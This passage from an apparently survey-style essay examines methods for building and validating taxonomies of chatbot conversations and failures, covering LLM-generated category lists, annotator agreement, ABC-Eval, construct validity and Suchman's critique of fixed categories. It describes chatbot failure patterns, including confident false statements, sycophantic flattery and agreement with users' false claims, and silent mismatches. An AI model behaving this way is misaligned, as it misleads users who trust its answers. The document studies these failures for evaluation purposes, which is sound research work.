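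CLIMB, the other main method, compares all the texts with one another before a model names any categories. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) designed it for job advertisements and describe it in *Building Data-Driven Occupation Taxonomies*. It first turns each advertisement into an embedding, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A language model judges whether sampled pairs of advertisements describe the same occupation, and a small classifier trained on those judgements scores every pair. A clustering algorithm then uses the scores to group the advertisements.

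Next, a language model writes a title and description for each cluster. The program drops titles that join two occupations, such as "Accountant and Bookkeeper", and merges duplicates. To build the levels above, one model proposes broader categories and another checks for categories that the proposal has left out, placed under two parents or made up. The first model revises the proposal until it passes, and the process repeats one level higher. These checks catch clerical mistakes but don't test whether the categories are helpful.

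Li and colleagues argue that processing in batches is a weakness of TnT-LLM because the model never processes the whole collection at once. In their test on American job advertisements, TnT-LLM's categories covered 79% of cases and CLIMB's covered 97%. They had adapted TnT-LLM's prompts to a new subject, so this may not be the best the method can do, but the result does show that its 99.5% coverage of Copilot conversations doesn't carry over to other material. Language models did all the labelling in this test, so high coverage means that a model assigned most advertisements to a category, whether or not it was the right one.

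### Comparison with expert lists

The most thorough comparison of the two methods with human work comes from software engineering. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) gave TnT-LLM and CLIMB the raw material behind eight taxonomies that experts had built by hand, and ran each method with five language models. The material was source code, bug reports, build logs and similar technical records, not chatbot dialogue, so the results are only indirect evidence about conversations.

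Each range in this table covers the five models that generated the lists. The agreement row gives Krippendorff's alpha among three language models that applied each list at its most detailed level.

| Measure | TnT-LLM | CLIMB | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality compared with experts, on a scale of 1 to 5 | +0.02 | −0.97 | |
| Recovery of the experts' categories, from 0 to 1 | 0.874–0.898 | 0.770–0.854 | |
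| Agreement between annotators | 0.567–0.647 | 0.489–0.586 | 0.585 |
| Average cost per list | $1.09–$27.34 | $0.13–$0.96 | |
| Average running time | 32 minutes–2.4 hours | 2–8 minutes | |

Language models gave the quality scores, but Nakashima and colleagues checked their scores against those of two human raters. On the first taxonomy they checked, three models agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The researchers excluded two other models, one of which agreed with both raters less often than expected by chance.

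The recovery scores look high partly because the measure does not penalise extra categories. For problems in quantum software, the experts' hierarchy had 92 categories across all its levels. TnT-LLM produced 307 on average and scored 0.96 for recovery, while CLIMB produced 83 and scored 0.79. A list more than three times as long as the experts' is more likely to include something that resembles each of their categories, but it would need pruning before use. Nakashima and colleagues also gave both methods the number of levels and categories the experts used, which researchers without an existing hierarchy wouldn't have.

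CLIMB did worst where similar wording was a poor guide to the underlying problem. For example, one build failed because it could not connect to a server in time. The experts had a category called "Timeout Issues", and TnT-LLM produced "Network Connectivity and Timeout Errors". CLIMB produced both "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness", and the annotators split between them. CLIMB came much closer to the experts on a collection of issues where the category was usually clear from the wording.

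Wan and colleagues had found something similar in conversations. Clustering Copilot conversations by their embeddings produced good subject categories but often missed what users were trying to do. Failures are probably even harder to categorize this way. The bridge conversation has almost the same wording as one with the correct year, so clustering would probably put the two together, and only an annotator who checked the date could separate them.

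Speed is the clearest advantage of both methods. Experts spent 328 hours on two of the eight taxonomies, while TnT-LLM generated counterparts in about 2.3 hours and CLIMB in under six minutes. The comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because the two methods' times do not include labelling the material or checking the list.

A list that resembles the experts' is not necessarily easier to apply. Agreement between annotators did not correlate significantly with how well a list recovered the experts' categories (0.19), but it correlated modestly with how little the categories overlapped (0.31). Annotators using the experts' own lists reached an average alpha of only 0.585, so part of the disagreement probably comes from the material or from the annotating models.

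### Assigning conversations to a given list

Wan and colleagues also tested how well a model applies categories. After people had edited the generated lists for clarity, three annotators and GPT-4 labelled each of 400 English conversations. For the main intent, agreement (kappa) was 0.55 among the annotators and 0.57 between GPT-4 and their majority label. For the main subject, it was 0.62 and 0.70. The comparison slightly favours GPT-4, because a majority vote removes some of the individual mistakes that lower agreement among the annotators.

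GPT-4 did much worse when annotators could choose every category that applied and only exact matches counted. Its kappa with the human verdict fell to 0.27 for intent and 0.10 for subject, compared with 0.42 and 0.47 among the human annotators. It assigned too many labels, and people had chosen only 44% of its subject labels. This matters for failure taxonomies because one reply can have several faults. Newer models may be more selective, but an evaluator who allows several labels should check whether the model assigns too many.

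In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) applied fixed categories on a far larger scale. They sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and had a language model classify one message from each, so no researcher read any of them. David Deming, a co-author, explained on the blog forklightning that some people keep a single conversation going indefinitely and switch between subjects, but a message on its own often lacks context. As a compromise, the model classified single messages but could see the ten before each one.

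The main list sorted messages by situation into 24 topics and was adapted from one that OpenAI already used internally. By mid-2025, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, and writing and seeking information made up about 24% each. Computer programming made up only 4.2% over the whole period.

Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers on 149 public conversations from WildChat, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the study's methods. The human annotators agreed moderately well on topic (kappa 0.46) but hardly at all on whether the user seemed satisfied (kappa 0.13).

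This is a reason to treat the satisfaction figures with more caution. Chatterji and colleagues report that good interactions went from about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 to more than four times as common by July 2025. The classifier judged each interaction by the user's next message, if there was one. In the bridge conversation, that message is "Great, thanks!", so the classifier would presumably rate the interaction as good.

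When Anthropic, which makes Claude, classified about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025, its researchers labelled some WildChat conversations by hand and revised the category definitions until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. This is a sensible way to find unclear definitions, but 80% raw agreement is a low standard for a rare category.

### Failures that users do not mention

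Potts and Sudhof used language models to look for failures directly. They took English conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, removed immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. The two researchers developed the categories mostly by hand. They explored the data separately, using rough labels from a Claude model as a guide, and each reviewed a sample of 100 conversations before they settled on eight patterns.

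| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| Confidence Trap | The assistant states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it |
| Silent Mismatch | The assistant gives a plausible answer to a different request |
| Drift | The conversation loses touch with the user's original goal |
| Death Spiral | The user keeps correcting the assistant, which keeps giving much the same reply |
| Contradiction Unravel | The assistant reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it |
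| Walkaway | The user stops replying, with the goal unresolved and no complaint |
| Partial Recovery | The assistant or user corrects an error, but the user's goal is only partly met |
| Mystery Failure | The conversation fails for no reason that the other patterns explain |

Claude Opus 4.6 then labelled the full sample and found a failure in 62,557 conversations, or 63%. Of these conversations, 79% had only invisible failures, 12% had only visible ones and 9% had both. Invisible failures include mistakes that users noticed but left without mentioning, as well as those they never noticed. The Walkaway was the most common pattern, and the Silent Mismatch and Confidence Trap were also frequent.

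All these numbers depend on the labelling. Potts and Sudhof had Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label 10,000 conversations in three ways: from the transcript alone, from a short report on the conversation alone, and from both. The report listed signals in the conversation, such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration". Opus, GPT-5.4 and a third model had tagged these signals beforehand, and the report showed where they had agreed.

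| What the annotators read | Overall kappa for failure status | Average kappa across the four statuses | Conversations given the same status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.62 | 0.46 | about 72% |
| Transcript and report | 0.77 | 0.63 | about 82% |
| Report only | 0.84 | 0.74 | about 88% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. Potts and Sudhof give 94% agreement for the version with only the report, but they count each conversation as four yes-or-no decisions, one per status. Two annotators who choose different statuses disagree on only two of the four decisions, so disagreement on 6% of decisions means disagreement on about 12% of conversations.

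Potts and Sudhof chose the version with only the report because it had the highest agreement. However, much of the rise could come from giving both annotators the same summary, which can increase agreement even if the summary is wrong. For the Confidence Trap, kappa rose from 0.51 with transcripts to 0.92 with the report. Yet when the models tagged the underlying signals, kappa was only 0.49 for "factual error" and 0.46 for "false confidence". The models still disagreed about which conversations contained a confident mistake, but the report had combined their judgments before the final annotators saw it.

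A more favourable possible explanation is that a report directs both models to the evidence that matters in a long, messy transcript. The agreement figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing the final labels with careful human labels would help, but Potts and Sudhof don't report doing this.

They say they relied on models because many conversations involved complex code, several languages or difficult analytical questions, and a thorough human review of even one could take extensive research. They also argue that the annotating models were much more capable than the chatbots under review and could therefore detect their failures reliably, and that high agreement is enough for studying broad patterns. This last argument holds if the models' mistakes are random, but if both models over-report failures in the same kind of conversation, they will agree and the totals will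 still be wrong. People could also check a few hundred of the 100,000 conversations, with help from models where necessary.

### Ten mystery failures

Opus used the catch-all category, Mystery Failure, for only ten of 100,000 conversations. A low count was likely because the instructions told the annotator to use the category sparingly and to "prefer a specific archetype if one fits even partially". Potts and Sudhof still take the count as a sign that their list misses few kinds of failure.

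The Walkaway also covers many cases that might otherwise have no category. Its definition requires an unresolved goal, no complaint and no further message from the user. In the sample, 63% of conversations had only one user turn, and almost any inadequate reply in such a conversation qualifies as a Walkaway. The label therefore does not identify the cause, which could be a wrong fact, a missing section or bad code. When the two models read transcripts, they agreed on whether the label applied only 49% of the time, with a kappa of 0.16. With the shared report, kappa rose to 0.81.

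Potts and Sudhof anticipated the objection about single-turn conversations and repeated the analysis without them. All eight patterns still appeared, and the Walkaway still applied to more than 65% of cases, so it is not just a product of very short conversations, though its definition remains just as broad. The invisible share of failures fell from 79% to 50%, meaning that when users had a chance to react, they reacted to at least one problem in about half of the failed conversations.

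The published agreement figures don't help in judging the catch-all category, Mystery Failure. Its reported kappa of 0.84 with 93% agreement is possible only if both models used the category for roughly a third of conversations. The figures nearly match those for conversations with no failure (0.85 and 93%), so the row may be mislabelled.

### The rerun on newer models

Potts and Sudhof tested whether the patterns would persist in newer models. They took 2,000 single-turn conversations from WildChat and had four models answer the same prompts: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4.1, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus then labelled the answers as before. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the newer models. Most of the remaining failures were invisible, and the Walkaway, Silent Mismatch and Confidence Trap were still the most common patterns.

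The drop in failures is large enough that some real improvement is likely, but the starting figure of 41.7% is hard to reconcile with the main sample's overall failure rate of 63%. If single-turn conversations in the main sample had failed at the same 41.7% rate, about 98% of the longer ones would have had to fail. The smaller sample probably differs from the main one. Opus was also grading its own answers in one of the four sets, and the argument that the annotator is far more capable than the chatbot no longer applies.

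The finding that failures remain invisible is much weaker, because a failure becomes visible only when the user reacts, and these conversations end before the user can. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that single-turn conversations leave little or no room for the Drift, Death Spiral, Contradiction Unravel or Partial Recovery. The rerun therefore can't show whether those four patterns have become rarer.

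Between the original replies and those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, replies that drifted off topic fell from 74 to 0, while replies that gave users more than they had asked for rose from 344 to 558. Potts and Sudhof suggest that newer models tend to write longer answers, which would fit this increase, but kappa for this signal was only 0.10. Apparent malfunctions rose from 30 to 69, with a much higher kappa of 0.78. Higher user expectations, a possibility Potts and Sudhof raise, cannot explain the rise in malfunctions because both sets of replies answered the same prompts, written in 2023 and 2024.

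## What shows that a taxonomy is valid?

Potts and Sudhof defended their labels mainly by showing that two language models assigned the same ones. Agreement is the easiest property of a taxonomy to check, but an evaluator who plans to rely on the counts needs answers to five questions:

1. Do independent annotators assign the same categories?
2. Do the categories cover the data, or do many items fit nowhere?
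3. Does each category add information that the others don't carry?
4. Do the category counts predict something that matters, such as users' ratings?
5. Do the categories measure the concepts in their names?

The questions are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. A taxonomy can pass one test and fail the next. For example, two annotators can agree perfectly on a category that duplicates another.

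### Agreement is not correctness

Low agreement between annotators is a good reason to distrust a category. High agreement is weaker evidence that the category is valid, because annotators can make the same mistake. Suppose two annotators read the bridge conversation and neither looks up the date. Both mark it "no failure", so they agree perfectly but are wrong. A third annotator who also trusts the assistant would make the label look more reliable, though it would still be wrong.

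*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that systematic errors like this one can persist even when agreement is high. According to *Beyond correlation* (2024), common agreement measures correct for random matches but are not designed to detect consistent mistakes, which machines tend to make.

Language models do share mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models in a panel gave the wrong label to 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts that into a number of independent votes:

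effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. With nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement between Potts and Sudhof's two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges.

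Comparing a model with people helps, but the result depends on which people. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one automated judge of text summaries with two human panels. Both panels were internally consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83. The judge seemed strongly validated when compared with one panel, but its scores were uncorrelated with the other panel's. The comparison used a single dataset and can't show which panel was right, but it does show that a claim of validation against human labels is incomplete without a description of the people who did the labeling.

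*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) argues that agreement deserves some weight, because researchers establish validity by accumulating evidence and human coding is one source of it. If a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, and both struggle with the same texts, the model is probably applying the definition in a similar way. This reasoning seems right for categories that depend on interpretation, but it helps less with the bridge conversation, which people and models could all mislabel even if they found it easy to label.

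Researchers can also raise agreement by making a taxonomy less informative. Suppose two annotators sort 100 bad replies into "wrong information" and "ignored question", and agree on 70. If the researcher merges the two categories into "bad answer", they agree on all 100, but a developer no longer knows whether to work on getting facts right or on answering the question asked. Merging categories never lowers raw agreement, because replies that both annotators put in the same category still match afterward. Kappa can fall if the annotators were good at telling the merged categories apart, but it often rises, as it did when Higashinaka and colleagues merged eight of their error types.

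Broad categories usually get higher kappas for the same reason. In *DeliData* (2021), a collection of group discussions, three annotators reached a kappa of 0.75 on the broadest level of labels, 0.71 on the next and an average of 0.53 on the most specific. An evaluator who compares two taxonomies by kappa alone will therefore tend to pick the coarser one.

### Testing coverage without showing the list

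Coverage is also easy to inflate, especially when the annotator helped write the list, as in the test by Shelby and colleagues. In a blind coverage test, annotators describe what went wrong in their own words before anyone checks whether each description matches a category. For the bridge conversation, an annotator might write "wrong year, and it sounded sure", which fits "wrong information". Another might write "never told the user where the date came from", and many taxonomies have no category for that.

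*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* includes such a test. Its conversations are debates in which several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The researchers used language models to build most of the taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates. It has six broad categories and 26 more specific ones, some of which are divided further.

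For the blind test, the researchers drew 200 failed debates at random and gave each to three annotators. They could match 93.4% of the errors the annotators described to a specific category and 98.1% to a broad one. The 6.6% that matched no specific category may be the most useful part of the result, because those are the errors an evaluator should check for missing categories.

Next, the annotators saw the taxonomy and assigned every category that applied. Their agreement, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for specific ones. The index is the number of labels two annotators share divided by the number of different labels the two used. If one chooses "recovery" and "consensus" and the other chooses those two plus "coordination", they share two labels out of three and score 0.67.

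Unlike kappa, the Jaccard index doesn't correct for chance agreement, which matters here because two of the labels apply to most of the failed debates. The researchers' automatic labeling found recovery failures in 94.9% of them and consensus failures in 83.4%. Two annotators who assigned both labels to every debate without reading it would agree perfectly. The score for specific categories is more informative because fewer of those categories apply to almost every debate.

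The coverage figures are good evidence that the taxonomy includes the common failures, with two reservations. Although the annotators wrote their descriptions without seeing the taxonomy, whoever matched those descriptions to its categories knew it. The recovery category is also so broad that most descriptions of a failed debate could fit it, since it covers any group that fails to detect, repair or preserve the better-supported answer. Having a second person match the descriptions independently would have shown how much the matching depended on judgement.

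The sample was also too small to reveal rare failures reliably. A failure that affects one debate in 200 has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 200. The researchers' saturation analysis shows the same problem. A random sample of 50 debates contained all the broad categories but only 81% of the 26 specific ones. That share rose to 95% with 500 debates and 99% with 2,000. Sycophancy appeared in just one of the 3,211 debates. The analysis counts only categories already on the list, so it can't show how many are missing.

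The sampling in *TRACER* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) makes a coverage test impossible. The researchers built a system that predicts, partway through a conversation about bookings or travel, whether it will fail. To interpret the failures, they defined four categories: missing information, contradiction between user and system, an unstable record of what the user wants, and drift to another task. An automatic heuristic assigned each failed dialogue a main category, and the researchers sampled 15 dialogues from each category for human annotation.

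The human label matched the heuristic's for 56 of the 60 dialogues, a kappa of about 0.91. All four disagreements were on dialogues the heuristic had labelled as missing information or an unstable record. But the sample included only dialogues that the heuristic had placed in one of the four categories, so the annotators could have seen a fifth kind of failure only if the heuristic had labelled it as one of those four. All 60 human labels were also among the four.

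Nourbakhsh and colleagues call the annotation a "structured second-pass interpretation", but they don't say whether annotators could see the heuristic's label, how many took part or how well they agreed with each other. If the label was visible, annotators may have chosen it in some of the 56 matches because it seemed plausible. The researchers are careful not to call the result ground truth. It suggests that people can recognise the four categories, but it doesn't show that four are enough.

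### ABC-Eval

ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation) is the most complete attempt to test whether individual categories are worth having. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) used it in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* to compare sorting with more familiar ways of evaluating a chatbot. The method is much less dated than the error rates they found. Those rates, such as common-sense mistakes in 15–20% of replies, don't describe current systems because they chose the chatbots in October 2021.

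The researchers tried six chatbots and dropped two that could not hold a satisfying conversation. Then 46 students had 400 conversations with the other four, 100 per chatbot, averaging about 30 messages. After each conversation, the student rated it from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including relevance, consistency and overall quality. After every two conversations, which were with different chatbots, the student also chose the better one on each quality.

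Paid annotators who had not taken part in the conversations then evaluated them in four ways. They rated whole conversations, rated individual chatbot messages, chose between pairs of conversations, and marked whether each chatbot message showed each of 16 behaviours. The behaviours came mainly from the work of Higashinaka and colleagues, and some of them, such as showing empathy, are desirable. Finch and colleagues divided the behaviours among eight tasks so that no annotator had to look for all of them at once. Before starting a task, annotators practised on three conversations, saw explanations of their mistakes, and qualified only if they made few errors on the third.

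A second annotator repeated the work on 100 of the conversations. Agreement was higher for most of the yes-or-no labels than for most of the ratings and pairwise choices. This makes sense because "Does this message contradict something the bot said earlier?" leaves less to personal taste than "How consistent was the bot, from 1 to 5?" The researchers describe annotator training as part of ABC-Eval, so the training may account for some of the higher agreement.

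#### Which labels predicted quality

For each label, Finch and colleagues calculated the share of chatbot messages in a conversation that had it. They then used regression to measure how much of the variation in quality ratings that share could explain. The ratings sensibly came from the students who had held the conversations. If an annotator had supplied both the labels and the ratings, a general impression of the chatbot could have influenced both and made them look related. A second set of regressions used the difference between two conversations to predict which one the student had preferred.

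The table covers the 12 labels whose relation to quality the researchers discuss. The last column gives how many of the six chatbot pairs differed on the label by a statistically significant amount at the 5% level.

| Label | What the chatbot does | Relation to users' view of quality | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense contradiction | Contradicts common knowledge | Among the strongest | 2 |
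| Empathetic | Responds well to someone's emotions | Substantial | 3 |
| Lack of empathy | Misreads someone's emotions | Substantial | 5 |
| Ignore | Ignores what the user just said | Substantial | 2 |
| Irrelevant | Interrupts with unrelated information | Substantial | 2 |
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts its own earlier message | Substantial | 5 |
| Partner contradiction | Contradicts or misremembers the user | Substantial | 1 |
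| Redundant | Repeats earlier information | Substantial | 3 |
| Fact usage | Uses expert knowledge accurately | Poor | 5 |
| Fact contradiction | Gets expert knowledge wrong | Poor | 6 |
| Life information | Describes its own "life" | Poor | 2 |
| Preference information | States its own preferences | Poor | 4 |

The other four labels cover messages that are uninterpretable, antisocial, a follow-up to the user's last message or a change of topic.

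Counts of specific behaviours related to empathy, relevance and consistency were generally better predictors of what users liked than annotators' ratings of the same qualities. Pairwise choices were the worst predictors.

Factual errors can matter even if they don't predict users' ratings. A user who believes that the bridge opened in 1936 has no reason to give the conversation a lower rating. Factual errors were also rare in at least one chatbot, Blender2, appearing in less than 1% of messages, and a rare event can explain little of the variation in ratings. A designer who kept only the labels that predict satisfaction would delete the category that the bridge conversation belongs to. Predictive validity depends on the outcome a researcher chooses, and users' ratings are a poor choice for failures that users can't see.

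#### Which labels added something new

Two labels can both predict quality and still carry the same information. If chatbots' irrelevant responses were always the ones that ignored the user, and vice versa, an evaluator could drop either label without losing information. To test for this overlap, Finch and colleagues put all the labels into one regression and removed them one at a time, each time choosing the label whose removal reduced the fit least. A label is distinct in this sense if the model explains less of the variation in quality without it.

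Most of the labels that predicted quality were also distinct from one another. The researchers single out lack of empathy, self-contradiction, redundancy, irrelevance, empathy, commonsense contradiction and ignoring the user. Ratings of whole conversations overlapped much more, probably because annotators who enjoy a conversation tend to score it highly on everything, so additional ratings provide little new information.

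As a set, the 16 labels also explained more of the variance in quality than any of the other methods. That comparison somewhat favours ABC-Eval, because each of the other methods had only seven measures, and extra predictors improve the fit even when they are useless. The researchers used adjusted figures that penalise extra predictors when deciding which predictors to remove, but the explained variance they plot is unadjusted. They also don't report testing the regressions on held-out conversations. The findings on individual labels are therefore more convincing than the size of the overall advantage.

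#### Comparing chatbots

The contrast was larger when testing whether one system is better than another, which is what most evaluators want to know. With 32 conversations per chatbot, ratings of whole conversations and pairwise choices about overall quality each showed a significant difference for only one of the six pairs of chatbots. Factual errors differed significantly for all six. Across all 16 labels, 53 of 96 tests were significant, compared with about five expected by chance.

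Some of this comes from the amount of data. Each chatbot wrote about 15 messages per conversation, so the tests for labels used roughly 480 yes-or-no judgements per chatbot, while the tests for whole-conversation ratings used 32 scores. Messages in the same conversation are also related, since a chatbot that has lost track of the conversation may ignore the user several times in a row. A test that treats them as independent will find differences too easily.

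The behaviour labels also took longer to collect than whole-conversation ratings. The final set of labels, which Finch and colleagues chose after seeing these results, took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 for rating the whole conversation and 19.9 for rating every message. They recommend whole-conversation ratings for measuring overall quality and behaviour labels for finding out what is wrong. That division seems right, though the study involved one group of annotators and four chatbots, and its ranking of the labels may not hold for others.

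### When categories predict by definition

A category can also appear to predict an outcome because its definition already includes that outcome. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* compares failed debates with 500 that reached the right answer. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35%. Recovery failures appeared in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones. For "persistent wrong framing", in which the models keep a mistaken interpretation after being offered a better one, the figures were 60% and 8%. The researchers conclude that successful debates differ mainly in how well the models recover from mistakes.

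These figures don't establish that, though it may be true. One of the recovery categories applies only when the models fail to turn a disagreement into a correct final answer, so a successful debate can hardly qualify. The instructions also told the annotating model that something had gone wrong in the failed debates, whereas it had to find errors in the successful ones without knowing the outcome. The researchers acknowledge this difference in labelling and interpret only the large gaps.

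A later experiment in the same paper suggests that even the large gaps may depend on the labelling. For each of 152 questions, the researchers took one debate that ended correctly and one that didn't. A model then looked for three types of error without being told which debates had ended correctly. The definition of one type, failed recovery, no longer mentioned the correct answer. The model found "premature consensus", meaning agreement without proper checking, in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong outcomes. In the earlier comparison, premature consensus had been 3.5 times as common in failed debates as in successful ones.

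The two comparisons differ in several ways, including their definitions and how they match questions, so the second doesn't refute the first. For instance, hard questions might produce both premature consensus and wrong answers, and matching would remove the resulting correlation. But to claim that a category predicts failure, an evaluator should use labels from annotators who don't know the outcome, and should compare conversations about equally difficult requests.

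### Measuring the concept

A taxonomy can pass all these tests and still have misleading category names. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces the idea to psychology, where researchers study things nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits. Many conversational failures can't be observed directly either. An annotator can see that a chatbot praised the user, but calling the praise "sycophancy" is an interpretation.

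Researchers gather several kinds of evidence for construct validity. The table's examples use a hypothetical category for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear.

| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the category cover every important part of the concept? | A definition that mentions only compliments would miss a chatbot that agrees with a user's false claim without praising anyone. |
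| Convergent | Do the labels match another accepted measure of the same thing? | Conversations labelled sycophantic should often be ones in which the chatbot drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects. |
| Discriminant | Do the labels stay separate from related but different things? | A warm, sympathetic reply that tells the user their plan is dangerous should not count. |

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) show what gathering this evidence involves. Their scale is a set of statements that a reader rates from 1 to 5 after reading a conversation, but a failure taxonomy would need the same kinds of evidence. They drew on earlier research and five dictionaries to write 30 statements covering nine aspects of sycophancy. Over three studies with 877 participants in total, they reduced these to eight in three groups: uncritical agreement,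 obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement.

Rehani and colleagues tested whether the scale responds to sycophancy by using chatbots instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. In the second study, the flattering chatbots scored 4.09 on average and the challenging ones 2.70. The third study found a similar but smaller gap. This is good evidence that the scale can detect obvious sycophancy, but ordinary conversations are unlikely to divide so clearly into flattering and challenging ones.

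The scale's content is less satisfactory. Several of the dictionaries define sycophancy as insincere praise, and the researchers' first list included statements about sincerity. They removed these statements, which caused statistical problems and related inconsistently to the others. The final scale is more coherent, but it no longer covers sincerity, which many people would consider central to sycophancy. Sincerity may also be impossible to judge from a transcript, in which case "flattery and agreement" would be a more accurate name.

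It is unclear whether the excitement group measures sycophancy or something separate, which is a question of discriminant validity. A chatbot can be enthusiastic about a conversation while telling the user that they are wrong, and participants gave even the challenging chatbots an average of 3.51 for excitement, compared with 3.93 for the flattering ones. Participants also tended to trust a chatbot more when they rated it as more excited, and less when they rated it as more obsequious. These relationships largely cancelled out in the total score, which was almost unrelated to trust in the second study, so an evaluator who recorded only "sycophancy" would miss both.

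Language models applied the scale differently from people. Rehani and colleagues had three models rate all 838 conversations in the collection used for the human studies, and all three clearly separated the two kinds of chatbot. The researchers conclude that automated raters can do what human raters do. But people rated the two kinds about 0.4 points apart on excitement, while GPT-4 and Claude each rated them about 2.2 points apart. The participants had read only a small selection of the conversations, which could explain part of the difference. The models may also have raised every score, including excitement, when they detected that a chatbot was sycophantic. In that case, three scores from a model would contain little more information than one.

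Researchers have used statistical models from psychology to extract underlying abilities from language models' scores on many tests. Kearns describes how the main "ability" they found appeared to be a stand-in for the language model's size. Reply length could distort a failure taxonomy in a similar way, since a longer answer has more chances to contain a factual error. Comparing replies of similar length, or counting errors per statement, would help separate length from accuracy.

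Researchers usually look for no more than one kind of evidence that their measurements are valid. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed papers from eight leading social science journals and found 27 that used language models to measure social concepts, mostly by labelling texts. These papers contained 50 measurement tasks. For 39 of them (38 in another passage of the review), the researchers tested convergent validity by comparing the model's output with an existing measure, usually human labels. They reported no validation for eight tasks and only one kind for 28 of the other 42.

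Desai and colleagues warn that relying on convergent validity alone can carry the faults of old measurements into new ones. If earlier annotators never looked up dates, a model that matches them perfectly will also miss the error in the bridge conversation. Desai and colleagues recommend having several trained annotators label each example, reporting agreement corrected for chance, and discussing disagreements to refine the concept. They also advise researchers who use a model for labeling to label part of the data by hand, because this forces them to decide what the concept includes.

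Many of the papers skipped that decision. In 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase and did not define it. In one task, they asked the model only whether a post was offensive. The label then depends on the model's own definition, and the researchers have no stated standard for deciding whether it is wrong.

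## Can a finite set of situations stand for all conversations?

Researchers can often resolve disagreement between annotators by rewriting a category's definition. Another objection to situation sets applies even when everyone agrees on the labels. The kind of situation people are in may depend on details that no list specifies in advance, so two conversations can fit the same definition and still differ in the respect that matters.

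The best-known argument for this view comes from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*. She worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where she studied people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. Its designers had assumed that people follow plans, so a machine could help them by working out which plan they had in mind. Suchman argued that people mostly improvise. They may have a goal, but they choose each step based on what has just happened, and often come up with a tidy plan only when they explain their actions afterwards.

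In the 1970s the AI researchers Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed dividing everyday life into typical situations, such as eating in a restaurant or going to a birthday party, and giving a computer a "script" of the usual events in each. Suchman replied that any description of what people need to know in such a situation is partial, and that researchers have no rule for deciding when it is complete.

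Suchman describes an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to write down a short conversation on the left side of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. The task grew longer as he demanded more accuracy. When he told the students to assume that he would know only what they had literally written, they gave up and complained that it was impossible. Every explanation they added contained something else that needed explaining. Suchman writes that the situation of any utterance includes "an indefinite range of possibly relevant features".

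A category such as "direct fact question" leaves out most of that range, including who is asking, why, and what they will do with the answer. Shelby and colleagues list 57 request types, though they accept much of the argument. They cite Suchman and agree that people adapt from moment to moment and often use a chatbot in ways its developers never imagined.

### Which differences matter

The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave the most direct defence of letting a finite set of categories stand for all conversations. He and Fernando Flores had designed The Coordinator, a message system in which office workers labelled what they wrote as a request, a promise or one of a few other acts. In *Do Categories Have Politics?*, Suchman (1993) objected that such labels impose somebody else's order on people's work, and that once a conversation is turned into a standard diagram, nobody can describe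 it in other terms.

Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, agreed that no system of categories captures everything about human interaction, but said this had not been the aim. He considered a set of categories valid if people can do something useful with it. His example was bookkeeping. His grandfather ran a small business by putting customers' money in his pocket and paying suppliers out of it, which worked until the business grew and he needed proper accounts. A ledger omits nearly everything about a sale, but the owner can still use it to see whether the shop is losing money.

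Winograd also conceded that categories suit some settings better than others. The Coordinator and its successors had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for organising discussion among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. This seems relevant to chatbots, which people use for both structured work and open-ended discussion.

Suchman had already made a similar concession about plans, comparing them to maps. Suchman points out that a map can omit most of the terrain because the traveller can also look at the ground. This helps the case for classification, but it also suggests that an evaluator who receives a table of counts needs to be able to go back to the conversations.

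For evaluation, a set of situations only has to separate conversations whose differences change how the system behaves. For example, if a chatbot answers factual questions equally well on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, the set doesn't need to separate those questions by day.

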